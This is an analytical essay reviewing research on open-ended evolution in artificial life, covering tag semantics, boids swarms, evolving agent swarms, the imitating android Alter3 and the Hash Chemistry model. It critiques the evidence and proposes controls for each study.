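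Researchers might close this gap by adapting the activity measures that Bedau and Packard developed. They could check whether particular combinations last longer than in a random model with the same number of posts and the same tag frequencies, and whether users who adopt those combinations get more responses, or stay on the site longer, than similar users who do not. If so, the combinations could reasonably be called adaptations. For now, combination is a plausible source of variety, and changing meaning is a possible hallmark of open-ended evolution that needs to be tested with better controls.

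### Semantic evolution as a kind of OEE

Semantic evolution is the only one of the 2019 editors' Tokyo categories with no counterpart on the York list. Besides the tags, Packard and colleagues also cited the patent study by Bedau and others, in which the keywords that characterise clusters of industries shift in meaning and importance over time.

But they were unsure whether it needed its own category. If meaning consists of relations between words, a change of meaning is a change in interactions, and their first category already covers new kinds of interactions. They kept it separate because it might be "sufficiently novel and important". They also observed that both their examples come from systems that people produce.

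Later work still lists the category, but it is hard to find any that builds on it. Cisneros's doctoral thesis, *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2022), which is mainly about cellular automata, includes it and credits Ikegami, Hashimoto and Oka. In 2024 Channon and colleagues again named it among the kinds of OEE, but none of the five articles they summarise is about it. One of those articles, by Channon, proposes that evolvability and major transitions could help a system's complexity grow faster, and so suggests a unified view of OEE. As the editors summarise it, that view does not include semantic evolution.

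The article closest to Ikegami's subject is *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* by Borg and colleagues (2022). They argue that human culture appears to be the only case of cultural evolution that is both cumulative and unbounded, and they cite language as one example of open-endedness that itself evolved. If they are right, human culture was a sensible place for Ikegami to look for open-endedness, but his result is also less surprising, because tags are a small part of human language and word meanings were changing long before websites existed.

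An example without people would therefore be the most valuable addition. Packard and colleagues suggest looking in biochemistry, where the "meaning" of a molecule could be its chemical function, which may change with its surroundings. For example, some proteins that work as enzymes in other tissues also help form the transparent lens of the eye. Ikegami and colleagues point to GARD, a model of early life in which a cluster of molecules passes on information through its composition rather than the order of its parts, much as a photo carries an unordered set of tags. They expect OEE in GARD for that reason, but they did not run the model to test this.

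## Swarms, the android Alter3 and autonomous machines

Ikegami's simulated swarms contain no people, so any novelty in them has to come from the simulation itself. They build on boids, a model of flocking that Craig Reynolds published in 1987. Each boid responds only to the boids near it, by three rules:

- separation: steer away from neighbours that are too close;
- alignment: turn towards the neighbours' average heading;
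- cohesion: move towards the neighbours' average position.

None of these rules mentions a flock, but flocks form anyway.

### Larger flocks

In the half of *Life as an emergent phenomenon* about swarms, Ikegami and colleagues found that large flocks form, organise themselves and collapse in more diverse ways than small ones. In *How to Make Swarms Open-Ended?*, Witkowski and Ikegami (2019) describe runs of this model with 2,048 to 524,288 boids. They write that behaviour changes qualitatively above "a few thousands or so" boids. Fluctuations are mainly in the boids' velocity in smaller flocks and in their density in larger ones.

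The density of boids was the same in every run, so the worlds with more boids were also bigger. If the world is a cube, its sides grew from half a unit to about 3.2 units. Some of the new behaviour may have appeared because the boids had more room, since a long, thin flock cannot form in a world shorter than itself. Releasing 2,048 boids as a single flock in the largest world would help separate the effect of numbers from that of space.

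A single flock is also hard to define. In *Dynamic organization of flocking behaviors in a large-scale boids model*, a follow-up from Ikegami's group, Maruyama, Saito and colleagues (2019) point out that a flock's members keep changing and that flocks merge and split. They used a clustering algorithm to identify individual flocks, and again found that a flock's dynamics depend on its size.

This is good evidence that large flocks are more varied, but that doesn't make them open-ended, just as a lake isn't open-ended because it has kinds of waves that a glass of water does not. These boids do not reproduce or mutate, and their rules never change.

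Witkowski and Ikegami make a stronger claim about size. They expect a further transition each time a swarm grows by three to four orders of magnitude, and say that in such a case "OEE is caused by increasing the size". If the first transition comes at N₀ boids and each later one needs a thousand times more, the number of further transitions by size N is roughly

k ≈ log₁₀(N / N₀) / 3.

With N₀ at 3,000, the second transition would come at 3 million boids or more. The largest run had about half a million, so only the first transition has been observed and the second is still a prediction. Even if the prediction is right, new behaviour would appear slowly, with the logarithm of size, as complexity grows in Geb, and someone would have to keep enlarging the world.

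### Swarms that evolve

Witkowski and Ikegami then replaced the three fixed rules with evolution. A small neural network controls each agent. Its 12 inputs are the signals arriving on two channels from six directions, and its outputs set the agent's direction and the signals it sends. Agents gain or lose energy, disappear when they run out, and copy themselves with mutations when they have enough. They reproduce while the simulation is running, so there are no separate generations.

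They propose that communication, concurrency and complexity help such a system keep producing novelty. Communication lets agents coordinate. Concurrency means that agents act and reproduce at different times rather than in step with a global clock. Complexity includes the number of agents and the richness of their environment. All three can create "bottlenecks" that let only some information through, such as a narrow signalling channel or a task that agents must master to survive. They argue that bottlenecks also stop a system from learning one solution too well and settling on it.

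The paper illustrates this with three studies, and in each the agents arrive at something that nobody had programmed.

In the first, agents search for food they cannot see, guided only by each other's signals. They evolve to swarm, which slows them down and keeps them near the food. In one run of a million steps, swarming became established around step 400,000. After that, selection relaxed and the population drifted into many different genotypes. Witkowski and Ikegami consider this diversity a strength of the model. But they also describe it as neutral drift, and Tierra produced only neutral variation after it reached stasis.

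The second study adds a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each agent does better by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. Cooperators nearly die out, but around step 50,000 a group of them emerges that is strong enough to survive. Defectors then invade, and the group either gets away or collapses and the cycle restarts. The system often ends up switching between two states, which can go on forever without producing anything new.

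In the third study, agents can sense food, but only very noisily. Without noise, agents that signal do slightly worse than silent ones. Above a certain noise level they do better, because a swarm averages out its members' errors. This is a collective invention, but again the study produced only one.

Witkowski and Ikegami accept that they have no proof of open-endedness, and say that all work in the field so far falls short of it. Packard and colleagues, who include Ikegami, nonetheless cite the evolving boids as an example of "rich large-scale spatial structure", which they call an especially interesting kind of open-ended evolution. Witkowski and Ikegami's more cautious description fits the results better.

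*Swarm Systems as a Platform for Open-Ended Evolutionary Dynamics* (2024) later supported the case for using swarms to study open-ended evolution, arguing that they have a vast space of possible designs, can form structures at several scales and tolerate disturbance. It adds that evolving a swarm to maximise a fixed objective is not adequate for this purpose, which poses a problem for the 2019 studies. Witkowski and Ikegami say that each agent in effect pursues its own objective, but within each study all the agents earn energy from the same task, and once they have solved it, little rewards new behaviour.

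In their 2019 paper, Witkowski and Ikegami distinguish "endo-OEE", where novelty comes from within a system, from "exo-OEE", where the system uses input from outside. They call Picbreeder a debatable case because the website relies on people to breed images by choosing the ones they like. By that standard, RoomClip is also debatable, as is Ikegami's next proposal, in which the outside input is a person standing in front of a robot.

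### How Alter3 imitates

Alter3 is an android with a camera in each eye and 43 joints, or axes, driven by compressed air. Ikegami's laboratory developed it with Hiroshi Ishiguro's at Osaka University. Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami (2021), in *Personogenesis Through Imitating Human Behavior in a Humanoid Robot "Alter3"*, explain how it works:

1. Software finds the head, shoulders, elbows and wrists of the person in view and converts their positions into angles for Alter3's joints.
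2. A simulator predicts how Alter3 would look if it made that movement.
3. The program compares the prediction with the camera image, using optical flow, a measure of how much each part of an image is moving.
4. If the two are close enough, Alter3 makes the movement. If not, it recalls the stored movement whose optical flow best matches the person's.

Alter3's memory holds the last 50 movements, each about three seconds long. When nobody is in view, the android recalls stored movements at random.

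A network of simulated neurons alters every movement, whether copied or recalled. If m is the intended command and g is the network's output, the joints receive

c = 0.9 m + 0.1 g.

Alter3 then stores the altered version. Masumori and colleagues compare this to Darwinian evolution because the memory copies movements with small changes and, when someone is present, selects those that match the person.

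In April and May 2019 the researchers exhibited Alter3 to the public in Düsseldorf for six sessions of four to five hours. Visitors could stay as long as they liked, and knew only that the robot could imitate them. The researchers plotted its poses with UMAP, which turns the 43 joint values of each pose into a point on a flat map where similar poses tend to lie close together. Poses from memory started out near the copied ones and then moved away, so Alter3 was doing more than copying. But when few people were around, its movements became almost static.

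The formula largely explains this. Each recall keeps 90% of the stored movement, so after n recalls in a row only 0.9ⁿ of the original is left. That is less than half after seven recalls and less than a tenth after 22. The neural network, which receives no input from outside, gradually replaces whatever people contributed. When nobody is in view, recall is also random, so the "Darwinian" process has no selection that could favour one movement over another.

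### Who is imitating whom?

To find out, Masumori and colleagues used transfer entropy, which measures how much one party's past helps to predict the other's next move, beyond what the other's own past already tells us. With one step of history for each, the transfer entropy from J to I is

T(J→I) = Σ p(iₜ₊₁, iₜ, jₜ) log₂ [p(iₜ₊₁ | iₜ, jₜ) / p(iₜ₊₁ | iₜ)].

Suppose a person raises or lowers an arm every second according to a coin toss, and a robot copies each move one second later. The robot's own past doesn't help predict its next move, but the person's past determines it. The transfer entropy is therefore 1 bit from person to robot and 0 from robot to person.

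In Düsseldorf, more information flowed from people to Alter3 while it was copying them directly. When it failed to copy someone and fell back on its memory, more flowed from Alter3 to people. Both differences were statistically significant across the six sessions. Masumori and colleagues conclude that people tend to imitate the robot when it fails to imitate them.

This is plausible, and familiar from playing with small children. But a robot that acts from memory follows the person's joints less closely by design, which lowers the flow from person to robot. The balance could therefore shift even if people imitated Alter3 no more than before.

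### A human partner and an android partner

For the online workshop in 2021, Ikegami, in *Can Mutual Imitation Generate Open-Ended Evolution?*, proposed interaction between people and machines as a new mechanism for OEE. Ikegami, in *ALTER3*, his slides for a seminar that December, describes four set-ups:

- Alter3 and Alter2, an android with the same program but a different body, imitate each other.
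- Alter3 and a person imitate each other.
- Two people "possess" the two androids, seeing through their cameras with virtual-reality headsets and moving their bodies.
- Alter3 imitates itself in a mirror.

When Alter3 copied its own reflection in a mirror, it immediately stopped moving and settled with its hands down. Two androids copying each other kept moving. Ikegami attributes this partly to differences between their bodies, which prevented either from copying the other perfectly, so errors kept disturbing the pose. With a person, he writes, mutual imitation "keeps creating new patterns". Using UMAP and transfer entropy, he concluded that the exchange with people was "far more dynamic and complex" than the one between androids. The abstract and slides don't include the number of participants, the length of the sessions or the size of the difference.

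The result does not yet show that *mutual* imitation matters. People move in more varied ways than Alter2 does, so a robot that copies them will also move in more varied ways, even if they ignore it. A simple control would be to show Alter3 a recording of a person interacting with it earlier. If its movements were just as varied, the human input alone would explain the result.

The possessed androids could help answer a different question, whether Alter2's body limits the variety. But with a person controlling each robot, two people are imitating each other through machines. It would be more informative to have a person control Alter2 while Alter3 runs its own program.

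### New movements that are "distinguishable to us"

In this study, Ikegami defines OEE by whether "we can continue to create new movements that are distinguishable to us". People therefore judge novelty as well as help create it.

Relying on human judgement has some merit, because people can filter out trivial novelty that counts of new tags would include. A robot that twitches at random never repeats itself exactly, but most people would soon say that it was doing the same thing over and over.

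But "distinguishable" is a weak standard, because random movement could meet it for longer than anyone will watch. Even if people could tell apart only two positions of each of Alter3's 43 joints, it would have 2⁴³ distinguishable poses, or about 8.8 trillion. At eight poses a second, going through them all would take some 35,000 years.

The measures also don't match the definition. Each point on Ikegami's UMAP plots represents the pose at one moment, so a wave and the same wave in reverse would cover the same points, although anyone could tell them apart. Transfer entropy measures influence, which can be high when one party keeps copying the same few gestures from the other. One could apply the definition directly by showing short clips to people who don't know what kind of partner Alter3 had and asking whether each movement differs from the earlier ones. The important result would be whether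 new movements keep appearing at the same rate over many hours, because a rate that is higher with human partners but then falls to zero would show only greater variety.

### Do machines need others?

The 2021 result may suggest that machines need others to stay inventive. Alter3 froze in front of the mirror, kept moving with another android and was most active with a person, so novelty increased as its partner resembled it less. Ikegami's slides also mention how creative children are when they imitate each other.

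The other reading is that these particular machines lacked an inner source of novelty. Both androids ran the same program. If it was like the one in Düsseldorf, each had two and a half minutes of memory and one fixed way of adding variation. Two such machines can give each other very little that is new, so their failure to match a human partner is weak evidence about machines in general.

The second reading requires fewer assumptions, and the Düsseldorf results support it, since Alter3's memory was bound to lose what people had put in. Ikegami could test it by giving the two androids different programs and much larger memories. If they kept producing new movements for as long as a person and an android do, a human partner would not be necessary. Both readings could be true, because a machine with a richer inner life might still benefit from a partner.

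### Ikegami on autonomous machines

Ikegami seems to hope that people can start a process that machines will later continue. In December 2021, his take-home message was that minds are "contagious" and can be copied from person to robot and from robot to robot. Eventually, he wrote, they become "the seeds of OEE, enabling the machines that make OEE". The android experiments support only the copying from person to robot, since the movements became poorer when the partner was a robot.

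Ikegami has long been interested in autonomy, and his laboratory's website lists it among the reasons for building artificial life in the real world. According to a project description at Miraikan, a science museum in Tokyo, one aim is to see how Alter develops original behaviour out of mimicry. Masumori and colleagues went further and wrote of a robot acquiring free will and becoming a person. They call spontaneous switching between the roles of leader and imitator a necessary condition for this, which is a much weaker claim than saying that Alter3 has achieved it. The Daiwa Anglo-Japanese Foundation's announcement of the December seminar, *Between Man and Machine* (2021), reports that Ikegami believes we have moved from the age of AI into the age of ALife.

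These statements mix two kinds of autonomy. Alter3 was autonomous in that it could run for hours without anyone telling it what to do, but its repertoire shrank when people left, so it lacked the kind of autonomy that matters for OEE. This may mean that a machine can act independently for a long time and still depend on people for anything new, though Ikegami does not draw that conclusion.

Recent work on Alter3 adds language models. CCBT's *Alter3* (2025), a profile by a Tokyo arts centre, describes the robot's focus as autonomy, physicality and self-consciousness. A language model gives a robot a far larger repertoire than 50 stored movements, so two androids with language models would be a much better test of whether machines can keep prompting new behaviour in each other. But language models learn from human writing. If the androids did well, it would be unclear how much of the novelty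 came from that writing, and the same question arises about RoomClip and its users.

### A test without people

In the 2021 abstract, Ikegami says that "we only find" OEE in human technology and in the evolution of life. Two years earlier, he and Witkowski wrote that "we barely observe" it anywhere else. Geb is one possible counterexample. Another comes from *Hash Chemistry*, by Hiroki Sayama and Ilya Horiguchi, a former master's student in Ikegami's laboratory.

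Their latest model is a square grid in which each cell is empty or has one of many types, and touching cells form a pattern. In each contest, the program picks two filled cells at random and uses a hash function to score the patterns they belong to. It then copies the winner over the loser, with some random deaths and mutations. No person supplies or judges the patterns once a run has started.

On grids up to about 300 cells wide, the number of different patterns that had copied themselves was still rising after 20,000 steps, with no clear sign of levelling off. If lasting novelty is enough for OEE, this is decent evidence against Ikegami's statement. But the patterns stayed at two or three cells. With 1,000 types of cell, as in the model's shorter runs, there are about 20 billion possible three-cell patterns, so the count could rise for a very long time without anything more interesting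 happening. The plateau in size also casts doubt on the paper's claim that this model achieved "unbounded complexity growth".

In at least half of the runs on larger grids, between 320 and 400 cells wide, one structure grew to thousands of cells or more and took over most of the copying. That structure then typically filled about 65% of the grid, whatever the grid's size. This resembles the outcome Ackley worried about, in which a finite world ends up with a single individual.

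This was partly because the edges of the grid cut off growing structures before they could take over. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges, the takeover happened in 29 of 30 runs, even on small grids. This result supports Witkowski and Ikegami's view that a change in size alone can produce a new kind of behaviour, and it also shows that the new behaviour can be less varied than the old.

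In another experiment, Horiguchi and Sayama made the winner of some contests between patterns depend on the particular pair, as in rock-paper-scissors, where no move beats every other. The runs produced the greatest variety of patterns when about 40% of contests worked this way. When all contests did, the patterns stayed small and simple. So interaction with others can increase novelty, as Ikegami proposed, even when the others are not people.
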